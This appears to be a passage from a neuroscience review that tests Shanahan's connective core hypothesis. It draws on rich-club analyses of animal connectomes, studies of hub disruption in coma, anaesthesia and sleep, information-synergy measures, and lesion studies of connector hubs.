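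An algorithm always split the network into two large modules. The team then adjusted this split by hand to produce five modules, which gave a slightly higher modularity (0.30 instead of 0.28) and made more anatomical sense.

The five regions with the highest betweenness were also the only ones in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections. All five had participation coefficients above 0.35, so the team classified them as connector hubs and proposed them as the pigeon's connective core.

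| Hub | Likely role or mammalian counterpart | In the rich club? |
|---|---|---|
| Nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) | Resembles the prefrontal cortex | Yes |
| Arcopallium intermedium (AI) | Premotor | Yes |
| Arcopallium dorsale (AD) | Premotor | Yes |
| Area parahippocampalis (APH) | Part of the hippocampal formation | No |
| Area corticoidea dorsolateralis (CDL) | Connections resemble those of the cingulate cortex | No |

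The connections listed in the study show why two of the five hubs, APH and CDL, are missing from the rich club. The three members, NCL, AI and AD, have all six possible connections with one another. APH has connections in both directions with AI and CDL but none with NCL or AD, and CDL has none with any of the three members. Of the 20 possible connections among the five hubs, 10 exist. All five hubs belong to the core under Shanahan's 2010 definition, but APH and CDL fit his stricter 2012 definition less well.

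Shanahan and colleagues also used a measure called knotty-centrality, which combines a central position with dense connections among the members:

KC(S) = (density of connections within S) × (share of the network's total betweenness held by S)

In the three-hub version of the twelve-node network, the hubs are all linked to one another and account for all the betweenness, so they score 1 × 1 = 1. In the pigeon, the highest-scoring set contained the three rich-club members and a fourth region, the mesopallium dorsale, but again left out the hippocampal hub.

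### How much the prediction was worth

In 2012, a year before the map was published, Shanahan named the hippocampal formation and NCL as likely members of the pigeon's core. The prediction was not blind, because the pigeon work was already under way. The more general prediction, that bird brains would have a core, followed from his 2010 book.

If five hubs were drawn at random from the map's 52 regions, the chance of drawing NCL and at least one of the three main regions of the hippocampal formation would be about 2%. The prediction's actual chance of success was much higher, because neuroanatomists already regarded NCL as a central associative region. NCL passed every test of centrality, but the hippocampal part of the prediction succeeded only under the looser definition.

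The similarity with mammals is most interesting for NCL, AI and AD, because they probably don't share an evolutionary origin with the mammalian regions they resemble. If they became hubs independently, similar demands may have shaped both kinds of brain. The hippocampus of birds and mammals, by contrast, probably derives from the same structure in a common ancestor, so its similar position in both networks may be inherited.

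The obvious next step would be to test whether crows have a more pronounced core than pigeons, but according to *Connectomes*, a 2023 review, the pigeon's was still the only bird connectome.

### The cat and the macaque

Shanahan could already cite wiring maps of two other mammals. In 2010 Gorka Zamora-López and colleagues analysed a map of 53 areas of the cat's cortex. *A predictive model of the cat cortical connectome* reports that they found a rich club of 11 hub areas. These came from four modules, which handle vision, hearing, bodily sensation and movement, and frontal and limbic functions. A connective core should include hubs from different modules in this way.

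The macaque map used by Harriger and colleagues combines 410 tracer studies and has 242 cortical regions with 4,090 connections. It has 14 nested rich clubs, with 12 to 45 members each. The smallest contains six prefrontal, two cingulate, two parietal and two temporal areas, and 64% of the possible connections among them exist. Ten of these 12 areas are also connector hubs, so this rich club nearly coincides with the connective core.

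The tracer data also show the direction of each connection. Shortest paths both enter and leave the macaque's club, but the balance differs between members. In the 34-member club, four areas received at least 25% more paths from outside than they sent out, and three sent out over 25% more than they received. The club therefore has the connections to both collect and distribute signals.

When Harriger and colleagues added the regions below the cortex, the innermost club was still entirely cortical. The only subcortical region in any of the larger clubs was one nucleus of the thalamus. This conflicts with the recent human map in which most members of the whole-brain rich club are subcortical. The species may differ, but the studies also used different methods.

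### The worm

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 2013 Emma Towlson and colleagues analysed the 2,287 synaptic connections among 279 of them and found a rich club of 11 neurons. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, a review, reports that these neurons, 4% of the total, take part in 52% of the connections between modules and account for 48% of the total connection distance. The efficiency of the network within the club is 0.92, which means that about 46 of the 55 possible pairs are linked directly if the other pairs are all two steps apart.

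Ten of the 11 are command interneurons, which control forward and backward crawling. The other, DVA, senses how the body stretches and adjusts its movement.

*The hourglass organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* traced paths from sensory neurons to motor neurons in the same wiring. Ten neurons were enough to cover 90% of these paths, and all ten belong to the rich club. The worm therefore has a bottleneck of a few neurons between its senses and its muscles.

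These neurons are the rich club for synaptic wiring only. Neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals that act at a distance. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps signalling by neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and finds a rich club of 156 neurons, more than half the nervous system. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports another rich club in the network of monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin. This club consists of sensory and motor neurons and contains none of the interneurons that make up the synaptic club.

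### The adult fruit fly

In October 2024, a set of papers described the wiring of a complete adult fruit fly brain. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports that the brain has 139,255 neurons. In *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed an earlier version of the wiring map, with 127,978 neurons and about 2.6 million connections, counting only connections with at least five synapses.

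They found a rich club of 40,218 neurons, about 30% of the brain's neurons, which includes every neuron with more than 37 connections. Two members are 5.4 times as likely to be connected as two neurons chosen from the whole brain, but nearly all of this difference comes from how many connections the members have. The club is only a few per cent denser than in null networks that preserve each neuron's number of connections.

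Even this small excess disappeared when Lin and colleagues used null networks that also preserved the rate of connection within and between the brain's 78 anatomical regions, as it did in the twelve-node example. The excess also disappears among neurons with more than about 92 connections, mainly because most of them are inhibitory and rarely connect to each other. In a connective core, these best-connected neurons should be the most tightly linked to each other.

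The fly's brain does not depend on a few hubs to hold it together. Lin and colleagues deleted neurons in order from most to least connected. Most of the network stayed in one piece until they reached neurons with about 50 connections, when it split into the left and right hemispheres. They contrast this with the worm, whose command neurons have no obvious equivalent in the fly.

The study also identifies 676 "broadcasters", rich-club neurons with at least five times as many outgoing as incoming connections. Many belong to the visual system, including cells that help to detect motion, and few lie entirely within the central brain. Although their name suggests a workspace, their signals reach many neurons but not necessarily many kinds of process.

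*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* casts further doubt on brain-wide broadcast. In a model based on the connectome, activity was best described by small, independent circuits, and stimulating one had little effect on neurons outside it, even though almost any two neurons in the fly are only a few connections apart. Real flies may behave differently, and the paper proposes stimulation experiments to find out.

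| Animal | Nodes in the map | Size of the rich club | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 53 cortical areas | 11 | 21% |
| Macaque | 242 cortical regions | 12 to 45 | 5% to 19% |
| Pigeon | 52 forebrain regions | 3 | 6% |
| Worm, synapses | 279 neurons | 11 | 4% |
| Worm, neuropeptides | About 300 neurons | 156 | About 52% |
| Adult fly | 127,978 neurons | 40,218 | 31% |

The shares are not directly comparable because a node is a whole region in the first three rows and a single cell in the others, and because, as Lin and colleagues warn, the size of a club depends heavily on the chosen cut-off. Membership can also change with how a club is defined. Smith, Hacker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order rich clubs and configuration models on general directed hypergraphs*, looked for clubs whose members join in larger groups instead of pairs. The members varied with group size and differed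 from those of the ordinary rich club.

### Rich clubs as by-products

Rich clubs may be common because brains easily produce them as they grow. The worm's rich-club neurons form early, before its body lengthens. Neurons in a small embryo are close together, so early ones can connect with little wiring, and growth then stretches their connections. This could produce well-connected neurons with long links even if evolution had never favoured integration.

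Wiring economy only partly explains the worm's network. *Neural Development Features* notes that the worm's connections are about twice as long in total as they would be if its neurons were arranged to save wiring. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* finds that neither saving wire nor the ancestry of the cells can account for the network on its own, and proposes a compromise between short wires and short paths. On that view, the need for rapid communication helped shape the worm's wiring, but crawling can benefit from rapid communication as well as thought can.

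In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, Rubinov tested whether rich clubs could be by-products of other features, using maps of brain regions in the mouse and the fly, each of which has two rich clubs. Model networks that reproduced only the modules and hubs of these maps also developed rich clubs. Biologists call a feature that arises as a side effect of others a "spandrel". If rich clubs are spandrels, the dense links among hubs may need no explanation beyond the one still needed for modules and hubs.

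### Can a worm have a connective core?

The nervous systems of worms, flies, cats, monkeys and people all have rich clubs, and so does the network of scientific co-authors studied by Colizza and colleagues. So having a rich club doesn't by itself show that a system is conscious or can think flexibly.

This also makes finding a connective core in the pigeon weaker evidence for the hypothesis. Suppose a clever animal is certain to have a core if the hypothesis is true, but 90% of nervous systems would have one even if it were false. Finding a core then multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Which regions of the pigeon's brain are hubs is better evidence than the fact that it has a core.

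If a core is necessary for cognitive integration but not sufficient, as Shanahan holds, the worm is not a counterexample. But then finding a core in an animal does little to confirm the hypothesis. A clever animal without a core would count against it, and the fly comes closest so far. It has flexible memory, learns its way around and makes decisions, but its neurons have no small set of dominant hubs. However, the coarser map of its brain regions does have rich clubs, and Shanahan never specified which level his hypothesis applies to.

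Another reply is that the core's size matters, and so do the processes connected to it, since those are the only ones it can combine. In the pigeon and the macaque, these include memory, several senses and the planning of action, whereas the worm's core mostly links its senses to crawling in two directions. Crawling is also the worm's most routine behaviour, and Shanahan expects routines to need the core least. The worm's rich club therefore resembles a core in its wiring but seems to have a different function.

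The definition of a connective core does not include this distinction, though it is a reasonable one. The 2012 version excludes worms and flies only because they have no telencephalon, whereas Shanahan wanted an account that did not depend on the anatomy of particular species. A better criterion would specify in advance how many kinds of process a core must join.

Simpler animals may also have some of the capacity. Shanahan begins his 2012 paper by observing that evolution has solved the problem of coordinating a brain's many processes at very different scales, from fewer than a million neurons in a bee to around 100 billion in a human. If integration comes in degrees, a small core might support a little of it. Researchers could test this by silencing an insect's hub neurons and checking whether it keeps its established habits but loses the ability to combine things it has learned separately.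 Worms are less suitable. Researchers can destroy their neurons one at a time with a laser, but damage to the command neurons disrupts the crawling that most behavioural tests rely on.

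## Brain recordings under anaesthesia, in sleep and in disorders of consciousness

Shanahan's hypothesis predicts that the hubs stop supporting varied, brain-wide coalitions when anaesthesia makes a patient unconscious, and start again when the patient wakes.

A drop in integration across the whole network is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than a disruption measured at the hubs, because integration can also fail in a network without hubs.

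### Coma

In *Hubs of brain functional networks are radically reorganized in comatose patients*, Achard, Delon-Martin and colleagues (2012) scanned 25 people a few days after an acute brain injury, most often caused by cardiac or respiratory arrest. They excluded eight for moving their heads too much and compared the other 17 with 20 healthy volunteers. They used 20 minutes of resting fMRI to build a functional network of 417 brain regions for each person, keeping only the strongest links.

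The patients' networks did not differ significantly from the healthy ones in average connectivity, global efficiency, clustering, modularity or the distribution of degrees, but their hubs were in different places. The precuneus and the fusiform gyrus, which are hubs in healthy people, had lost many of their links, while the angular gyrus, normally poorly connected, had gained links. The results were similar when the team measured betweenness or participation instead of degree.

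Achard and colleagues summarised the change with a hub disruption index, κ. For each region, they plotted the healthy average on the horizontal axis and the patient's difference from that average on the vertical axis. κ is the slope of the best-fitting line. Suppose three regions have degrees of 10, 20 and 30 in healthy people:

| Degrees in the patient | Differences | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
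| 20, 20, 20 | +10, 0, −10 | −1 |
| 30, 20, 10 | +20, 0, −20 | −2 |

For degree, the patients as a group had a κ of about −0.8, and the index was negative in every patient. A complete reversal of hubs and non-hubs would have given −2, while a value near −1 means that the healthy map barely predicts which regions are well connected in the patient. The patients' networks still had a normal range of degrees, so the hubs had moved rather than simply levelled out, partly to different places in different patients.

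This fits the idea that consciousness depends on particular hubs, but the injury could also explain it. Hubs use more glucose than other regions, so a lack of oxygen may damage them most, whether or not their failure causes the coma. The index was not significantly related to the depth of the coma, but most patients scored so near the bottom of the scale that a relation would have been hard to detect. With only 17 patients, the study could also have missed real differences in the global measures.

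Hub disruption can also occur in people who are conscious. Oujamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Functional hub disruption emphasizes consciousness recovery in severe traumatic brain injury*, studied patients one month and three months after injury. At the first scan, they analysed the networks of 24 patients and found significant disruption, although 15 were conscious and the other nine minimally conscious. Some connections were abnormally weak and others abnormally strong. Edlow and Massimini (2023) comment on this study in *Are disorders of consciousness ‘dis’connection or ‘dys’connection syndromes?*, and ask whether disorders of consciousness come from lost connections or from faulty ones.

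### Propofol and other anaesthetics

Healthy volunteers under anaesthesia have no brain injury to confuse the comparison. In 2013 a team led by Heonsoo Lee and UnCheol Lee used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, and found that the main hub moved from the parietal to the frontal region when propofol made people unconscious. *Functional and Topological Conditions for Explosive Synchronization Develop in Human Brain Networks* reports that hubs at the back of the head weakened under anaesthesia and recovered along with consciousness. Unlike in coma, the whole network also changed, with lower global efficiency and higher modularity.

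Propofol also moves the alpha rhythm towards the front of the head. This could account for part of the shift, because electrodes that pick up the same strong rhythm could look like a new hub. It is less likely to explain the weakening of the posterior hubs in the second study, because its recordings showed no consistent forward shift in alpha power.

fMRI gives a different picture. *Reorganisation of Brain Hubs across Altered States of Consciousness* compared volunteers at rest and under light and moderate propofol sedation. κ was negative for each increase in sedation, and the network's modules persisted. Visual, auditory and sensorimotor regions lost connections, while regions below the cortex gained them. EEG is not well suited to detecting such a gain because it mainly picks up activity in the cortex.

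| State and method | Hubs weakened | Hubs strengthened | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma, fMRI | Precuneus, fusiform gyrus, occipital cortex | Angular gyrus, parts of prefrontal and temporal cortex | No significant change |
| Propofol sedation, fMRI | Visual, auditory and sensorimotor regions | Subcortical regions | Modules persisted |
| General anaesthesia, EEG | Back of the head | Front of the head, in Lee's study | Less efficient and more modular, in the later study |

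The functional hubs moved in all three cases, but not from the same regions. Most of the regions that lost connections under sedation specialise in a single sense or in movement, so they are poor candidates for a connective core. Among the regions where hubs weakened, Shanahan emphasised only the precuneus.

*Normal Brain Response to Propofol in Advance of Recovery* describes an unresponsive patient whose hubs shifted from parietal to frontal regions under propofol, as they do in healthy people, and who later recovered. In two patients in *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels*, the hubs became concentrated at the back of the brain instead. Unconsciousness therefore does not always come with a frontal shift, at least in injured brains.

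The arrangement of connections can change even when their average strength does not. *Network Efficiency and Posterior Alpha Patterns Are Markers of Recovery* reports on eight volunteers anaesthetised for three hours. Network efficiency fell significantly while they were unconscious, but the phase-lag index, a measure of how consistently two signals are out of step, did not distinguish the states. Efficiency can fall with or without a change in the hubs, so the finding concerns integration in general.

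### Deep sleep

Sleep removes consciousness without a drug or an injury. In 2012 Mélanie Boly and colleagues scanned 13 healthy people awake and in non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages. During sleep, large networks split into smaller, more independent modules. This would make it harder for distant processes to form a coalition, but it does not show that hubs had failed.

Researchers disagree about how far networks break down. *Brain Map of Intrinsic Functional Flexibility in Anesthetized Monkeys and Awake Humans* cites studies in which patterns such as the default mode network persisted in unconscious rodents and primates, and others in which connectivity broke down within and between networks under anaesthesia and in deep sleep.

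The scale of the recording may explain some of the disagreement. *Single-cell resolution functional networks during unconsciousness are segregated into spatially intermixed modules* (2026) used calcium imaging, in which active cells light up, to follow many individual neurons across a wide area. Networks of single cells were more segregated in sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. Cells from different modules were mixed together in space, so averaging the cells in each small patch of tissue hid the difference. fMRI averages over far more cells, so a network that looks normal in fMRI may still have broken down at a finer scale.

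### Fewer patterns, closer to the anatomy

Shanahan's theory requires varied coalitions, so changes in brain patterns over time should be more informative than an average over a whole scan. In 2015 Pablo Barttfeld and colleagues examined these changes in macaques. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* summarises their finding that activity in awake animals moved quickly through many different brain-wide patterns, whereas under anaesthesia it was more static and resembled the map of anatomical connections.

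Athena Demertzi and colleagues extended this to people in 2019. Healthy volunteers and minimally conscious patients, who show inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, often had a complex pattern in which some regions were active together and others in opposition. Unresponsive patients mostly had a simpler pattern of weak coordination that followed the brain's anatomy. Anaesthesia made this simpler pattern more common. The complex pattern also appeared in patients who seemed unresponsive but could imagine playing tennis when asked.

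*A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics* objects that patients who can do this must have considerable cognitive ability as well as consciousness. The complex pattern might therefore reflect cognition or responsiveness. This is a serious problem for any theory of consciousness, but a smaller one for Shanahan's 2012 account, which is mainly about cognition.

*Transient brain activity dynamics discriminate levels of consciousness during anesthesia* finds that in macaques, large networks keep their spatial layout under anaesthesia but their timing changes. Each network stays active for longer, and different anaesthetics produce different combinations of active networks. Longer-lasting states would be expected if coalitions replaced one another less readily. Neither this result nor the loss of complex patterns shows that the coalitions were competing for hubs.

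### Hub stability in a whole-brain model

In *Loss of consciousness reduces the stability of brain hubs*, López-González, Panda and colleagues (2021) studied hubs and integration together. They compared 35 healthy people with 33 minimally conscious patients and 15 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, who open their eyes but show no signs of awareness. They also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers before, during and after propofol sedation.

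The team measured how closely the fMRI signals of each pair of regions were in phase. Integration is high when regions readily join into one large cluster, and segregation is high when they form separate clusters. Fluctuation is the standard deviation of whole-brain synchrony over time. The model treats each region as an oscillator, and the coupling g sets how strongly regions influence one another through the wiring.

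| Group | Integration | Segregation | Fluctuation | Coupling g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| Minimally conscious | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Unresponsive | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Before propofol | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Sedated | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| Recovered | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1.4 |

Propofol and brain injury changed every measure in the same direction, and the volunteers' values partly recovered when they woke. However, no measure differed statistically significantly between minimally conscious patients, who show signs of consciousness, and unresponsive patients, who do not. Much of the contrast between patients and healthy people may therefore reflect the injury rather than the loss of consciousness.

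Synchrony patterns also recurred less often in the patients and the sedated volunteers. This seems to conflict with the more static patterns in anaesthetised macaques, since static patterns should recur more. One possible explanation is that when synchrony is weak, noise makes each brief sample look different even though the brain has fewer real patterns.

The finding about hubs comes from fitting the model. As in the model by Deco and colleagues, one parameter, here called *a*, determines whether a region is noisy (below zero) or has a steady rhythm (above zero). In awake people, the structural hubs had strongly negative values, so they were very stable. The hubs became less stable and more like other regions in the low-consciousness states, and their stability returned after sedation.

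This is more relevant to a connective core than a shift of functional hubs is, because López-González and colleagues chose the hubs by their wiring. But a region in the model is most sensitive to input when a is near zero, so a fall in stability should make a hub easier to influence, while the lower coupling reduces the influence that reaches it. The result shows that hubs lose their distinctive dynamics, but not whether they also lose their ability to connect coalitions.

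### Synergy

Functional connectivity can also miss cases where two regions jointly determine what a third does but neither is correlated with it individually. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only X or only Y has an even chance of guessing Z, while someone who knows both can work it out with certainty.

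The coins together provide one bit of information about Z, and all of it is synergy, information that two sources give only when they are considered together. Two other rules for Z provide the same total in different ways:

| Rule for Z | Bits from X alone | Bits from Y alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of X and Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| X, Y and Z all record the same toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
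| Z copies X, and Y is a separate toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to X |

The information from both sources is the sum of the redundant part, the part unique to each source and the synergistic part. Integrated information decomposition applies this idea to a system that changes over time. The sources are the past states of two brain regions, X and Y, and the targets are their future states. Information can be redundant, unique to X, unique to Y or synergistic in the past, and any of these four in the future, which gives 16 combinations. For example, information that was unique to X in the past and is unique to Y in the future has been transferred from X to Y.

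Working with fMRI signals requires a rule for calculating the parts. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, give these formulas:

redundancy = smallest of I(past X; future X), I(past X; future Y), I(past Y; future X) and I(past Y; future Y)

synergy = I(both pasts; both futures) − larger of I(past X; both futures) and I(past Y; both futures)

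I is the number of bits that one set of signals provides about another. The synergy formula measures how much information the two regions together provide beyond what the better predictor provides alone.

This measure of synergy can be positive even when two regions do not interact. Suppose X and Y are independent and each one's past provides 1 bit about its own future. The two pasts together provide 2 bits and the better single predictor provides 1, so the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit of synergy. High synergy between regions may therefore partly reflect activity that is predictable but different in each region, rather than integration between them.

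Φ_R, the revised measure of integrated information that Mediano and colleagues applied to Shanahan's oscillators, avoids this problem. It is 0 for two independent regions.

### The synergistic workspace

Luppi and colleagues used synergy to define a workspace and Φ_R to test how it changes in unconsciousness. They began with resting-state fMRI from 100 healthy people and divided the brain into 454 regions. They ranked the regions by total synergy with all other regions, and again by total redundancy. The workspace consists of the regions that rank higher for synergy than for redundancy, which are mainly in prefrontal and parietal cortex. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares this synergistic core with one found in the middle layers of language models.

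They then divided the workspace into gateways, which collect information from specialised modules, and broadcasters, which send it back out. They calculated each region's participation coefficient twice, once from synergistic links and once from redundant links. Gateways are the regions that rank higher on the synergistic coefficient than on the redundant one, and broadcasters are the reverse. They reasoned that a gateway has to combine different information from many modules, whereas a broadcaster sends many modules copies of the same information.

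The gateways were mostly in the default mode network and the broadcasters mostly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, where the global neuronal workspace hypothesis predicts they would be.

To study the loss of consciousness, the team calculated Φ_R between every pair of regions in 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and in 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness. They looked for connections that were weaker in patients than in healthy people and also weaker during anaesthesia than during both wakefulness and recovery.

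The regions with consistent losses were all gateways in the default mode network, including the precuneus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex. Some connections of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which contains many broadcasters, grew stronger. But these increases depended on the method of analysis, unlike the losses in the precuneus and medial prefrontal cortex. The team found no losses common to all three comparisons when it used the unrevised formula for integrated information.

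If the labels are correct, consciousness fails when information cannot enter the workspace, even though the broadcasting regions keep much of their integration. This result would fit poorly with an account that explains unconsciousness mainly by a failure of frontal broadcasting. It fits Shanahan's proposal better, because the affected regions include the precuneus and other areas near the midline. Luppi and colleagues write that their results confirm and expand his hypothesis.

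"Confirm" is too strong, because the study does not measure broadcast. Φ_R and the measures of synergy and redundancy do not show the direction of influence between regions, so two regions can be redundant because one sends signals to the other or because both receive the same signal from a third. The labels are also relative, since comparing ranks within the workspace will almost always put some regions on each side, even if none of them collects or broadcasts anything. Because the synergy formula can count independent activity as synergy, it is less certain which regions belong to the workspace than that Φ_R later falls.

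One study that did estimate direction, *Disrupted multi-scale topological organization of directed functional brain networks*, gives some support to the idea of a failed gateway. It reports that the precuneus had fewer incoming and more outgoing links in patients than in healthy people. However, it inferred direction from delays between fMRI signals, and an injury that changed the delay between neural activity and blood flow could produce a similar result.

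*Consciousness-specific dynamic interactions of brain integration and functional diversity* had already found that propofol, oxygen loss and traumatic injury all reduce integration in the posterior part of the default mode network. The reductions were greatest when the brain was otherwise highly integrated. This study used the same groups of volunteers and patients, so it is not independent confirmation.

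Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that scanning people at rest may have exaggerated the role of the default mode network and understated that of the lateral prefrontal cortex. To test the connective core hypothesis, researchers would also need to compare conscious and unconscious processing of the same stimulus or task.

### Integration in four species

Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, calculated Φ_R in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. They averaged it over all pairs of regions, so the main result is about whole-brain integration rather than hubs.

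| Species | Anaesthetic | Change in mean Φ_R |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Sevoflurane | Fell, and rose again on recovery |
| Macaque | Sevoflurane, propofol or ketamine | Fell with all three |
| Marmoset | Sevoflurane, propofol or isoflurane | Fell with all three |
| Mouse | Halothane | Fell |
| Mouse | Medetomidine with isoflurane | No significant fall |

The samples were small, with 15 people and only a few monkeys scanned repeatedly, but the result was similar across species and drugs. This is strong evidence that integration between regions normally falls under anaesthesia, but weak evidence for a core, because a uniform loss of interaction across the brain would also lower the average.

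### Blood flow, movement and missing patients

fMRI measures oxygen in the blood, and anaesthetics also change breathing, heart rate and the tone of blood vessels. These effects could alter the signals even if the neurons behaved normally. Using several drugs helps, because a shared result is less likely to come from a side effect of one drug. In the 2024 study, Luppi and colleagues also corrected the signals for the delayed response of blood flow, and they cite recordings made with electrodes on the brains of monkeys, which likewise showed a shift away from synergy under anaesthesia. EEG has no such dependence on blood flow, so the weakening of posterior hubs in EEG cannot be a vascular effect.

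Head movement can create or hide correlations between brain regions. Awake volunteers and patients with brain injuries may move differently, while people under deep anaesthesia move little. Achard and colleagues corrected for movement and found no significant difference between their groups in the movement that remained, so movement is unlikely to explain the relocated hubs.

Excluding people who move shrinks the sample, though. Achard's team excluded about a third of its patients for this reason. In the 2024 study, Luppi's team recruited 71 patients but analysed 22, after excluding those with too much movement, extensive brain damage or scans that the software could not process properly. The results may not hold for patients with the most severe injuries.

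### Unresponsive but conscious

Nearly all of these studies use responsiveness to decide who is conscious, yet people can have experiences without responding. Luppi and colleagues note that up to 27% of people report dreams after anaesthesia, and they cannot rule out that some of their own volunteers were conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. The volunteers had stopped responding to speech, but physical stimulation could still rouse them. The patient group also included minimally conscious people, so not all of its members were unconscious.

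People often describe vivid dreams after ketamine anaesthesia, but ketamine lowered Φ_R in macaques, as propofol and sevoflurane did. Macaques cannot report whether they dreamed, but if they did, the fall in Φ_R reflects disconnection from the environment rather than the absence of experience.

A better design is to wake people repeatedly and ask what they were experiencing. The review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* describes how Casey and colleagues did this during natural sleep and during sedation with propofol or dexmedetomidine, and analysed the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening. This lets researchers compare dreaming with unconsciousness in people who are equally unresponsive. The review found only seven studies of brain activity during such dreams.

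Applying this method to hubs could separate Shanahan's dynamical integration from cognitive integration, since a dreaming brain may have the first without the second. The hubs would be more closely tied to experience if they recovered during dreams, and to cognition or contact with the outside world if they recovered only on waking.

### Do failing hubs cause unconsciousness?

Hubs can show the largest change even when the cause affects all regions in the same proportion. Suppose a hub's connections have a total strength of 20, an ordinary region's total is 4, and a drug halves the strength of every connection. The hub loses 10 and the ordinary region loses 2. The hub disruption index is then (−10 + 2)/(20 − 4) = −0.5, although the drug had no specific effect on the hub.

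A uniform weakening of connections cannot explain all the results. Achard and colleagues compared networks with the same number of links, and halving the strength of every connection would leave the strongest links in the same places. It also would not explain why some regions became better connected in both coma and propofol sedation. Still, hubs could move because of changes elsewhere in the network.

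Local effects of the drugs are one possible source of such changes. *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* compares more than 6,000 features of neural activity in humans, macaques, marmosets, mice and nematodes. Anaesthesia shortened the time over which local activity stays similar to itself, and this shortening was associated with lower synchrony between regions.

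The 2026 study by Luppi and colleagues also suggests that local circuits are important. The regional loss of integrated information matched the expression of a gene that marks a type of inhibitory neuron. In computer models, varying the strength of inhibition according to this gene's expression changed how well the whole brain integrated information. Anaesthetics might therefore disrupt the hubs by changing local inhibition in many places, without specifically targeting the hubs.

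Recordings alone cannot show which changes cause which, because the drug affects the whole brain at once. When Luppi and colleagues electrically stimulated the central thalamus of anaesthetised macaques, the animals woke and integrated information rose again, even though they were still receiving the drug. The thalamus can evidently control integration across the brain, but it is not part of the telencephalon, which is where Shanahan placed the core in 2012.

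## Damage to hubs and electrical stimulation

A stroke can destroy one hub and spare most of the brain, and an electrode can disturb a hub for a few seconds, whereas an anaesthetic acts on the whole brain. If the connective core works as Shanahan proposes, damage to a connector hub should disrupt regions far from the injury and impair many abilities, while damage to a provincial hub should have narrower effects.

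### Strokes and tumours in connector regions

In *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption*, Gratton, Nomura and colleagues (2012) scanned 35 patients at rest (25 with strokes, six with traumatic injuries and four with tumours), as well as 24 healthy people. From the healthy scans they calculated each region's participation coefficient and its number of functional links within its own module. They then gave each patient two damage scores by averaging each of these measures across the damaged regions, weighted by how much of each region the lesion had destroyed.

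Patients with more damage to connector regions had less modular networks (r = −0.41). Damage to regions with many links inside a module had no such effect (r = 0.14), and neither did lesion size. Two patients had lesions of about the same size, but modularity was 0.48 in the one with little connector damage and 0.21 in the one with a lot.

The pattern also appeared in the undamaged hemisphere, where the correlation was −0.44. This result is less secure, because the correlation ranged from −0.09 to −0.44 depending on how many links the team kept in each network. The patients were much older than the healthy group (mean age 60 versus 24), so age could explain why their networks were less modular on average. Age is less likely to explain the differences among the patients.

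The direction of the effect is surprising. In the three-hub version of the twelve-node network, deleting a hub makes the network more modular:

| Node deleted | Links left | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary node (A2) | 18 | 0.48 |
| Connector hub (A1) | 16 | 0.57 |

The same thing happens in simulations that delete nodes from brain networks, according to *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*, which discusses why real and simulated lesions have different effects. In the study by Gratton and colleagues, healthy people with fewer connector regions also had more modular networks. The patients' networks must therefore have changed by more than the loss of the damaged region's links. Connector hubs may help to keep modules distinct as well as join them. Shanahan's theory needs a balance of segregation and integration, but it gives the hubs a role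 only in integration. The finding therefore supports the importance of connector hubs more than it supports his account of what they do.

### Thinking after damage to a hub

In 2014 David Warren and colleagues tested whether such damage also affects thinking. The University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts* (2014) describes their study, which used long-term records of 30 patients. Nineteen had damage to one of six "target" hubs, where activity is correlated with that of several brain systems. The other 11 had damage to one of two control sites, which have many functional links but connect fewer systems.

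On average, the patients with damage to target hubs had significant impairments in all nine areas tested: attention, perception, memory, language, movement, reasoning, executive functions, emotional functions and adaptive functions. The control group had significant impairments only in the last three. The target group did significantly worse than the control group in every area except perception and emotional functions.

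This supports Shanahan's decision to define the core by connections between modules instead of by degree alone. But the deficits were broader than his theory predicts. Speaking and moving are practised skills, which should depend on the core much less than new combinations of skills do. A lesion also destroys a region's local function, and the tests could not separate the effects of losing that function from the effects of losing a hub.

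In a follow-up, *Brain Network Theory Can Predict Whether Neuropsychological Outcomes Will Differ* (2017), clinical neuropsychologists predicted patients' deficits from the location of their lesions, then rated how well the predictions matched the severity and breadth of the actual deficits. The network theory helped predict where outcomes would differ from the clinicians' expectations. The sample was again 19 target patients and 11 controls, probably the same people, so this is not an independent replication.

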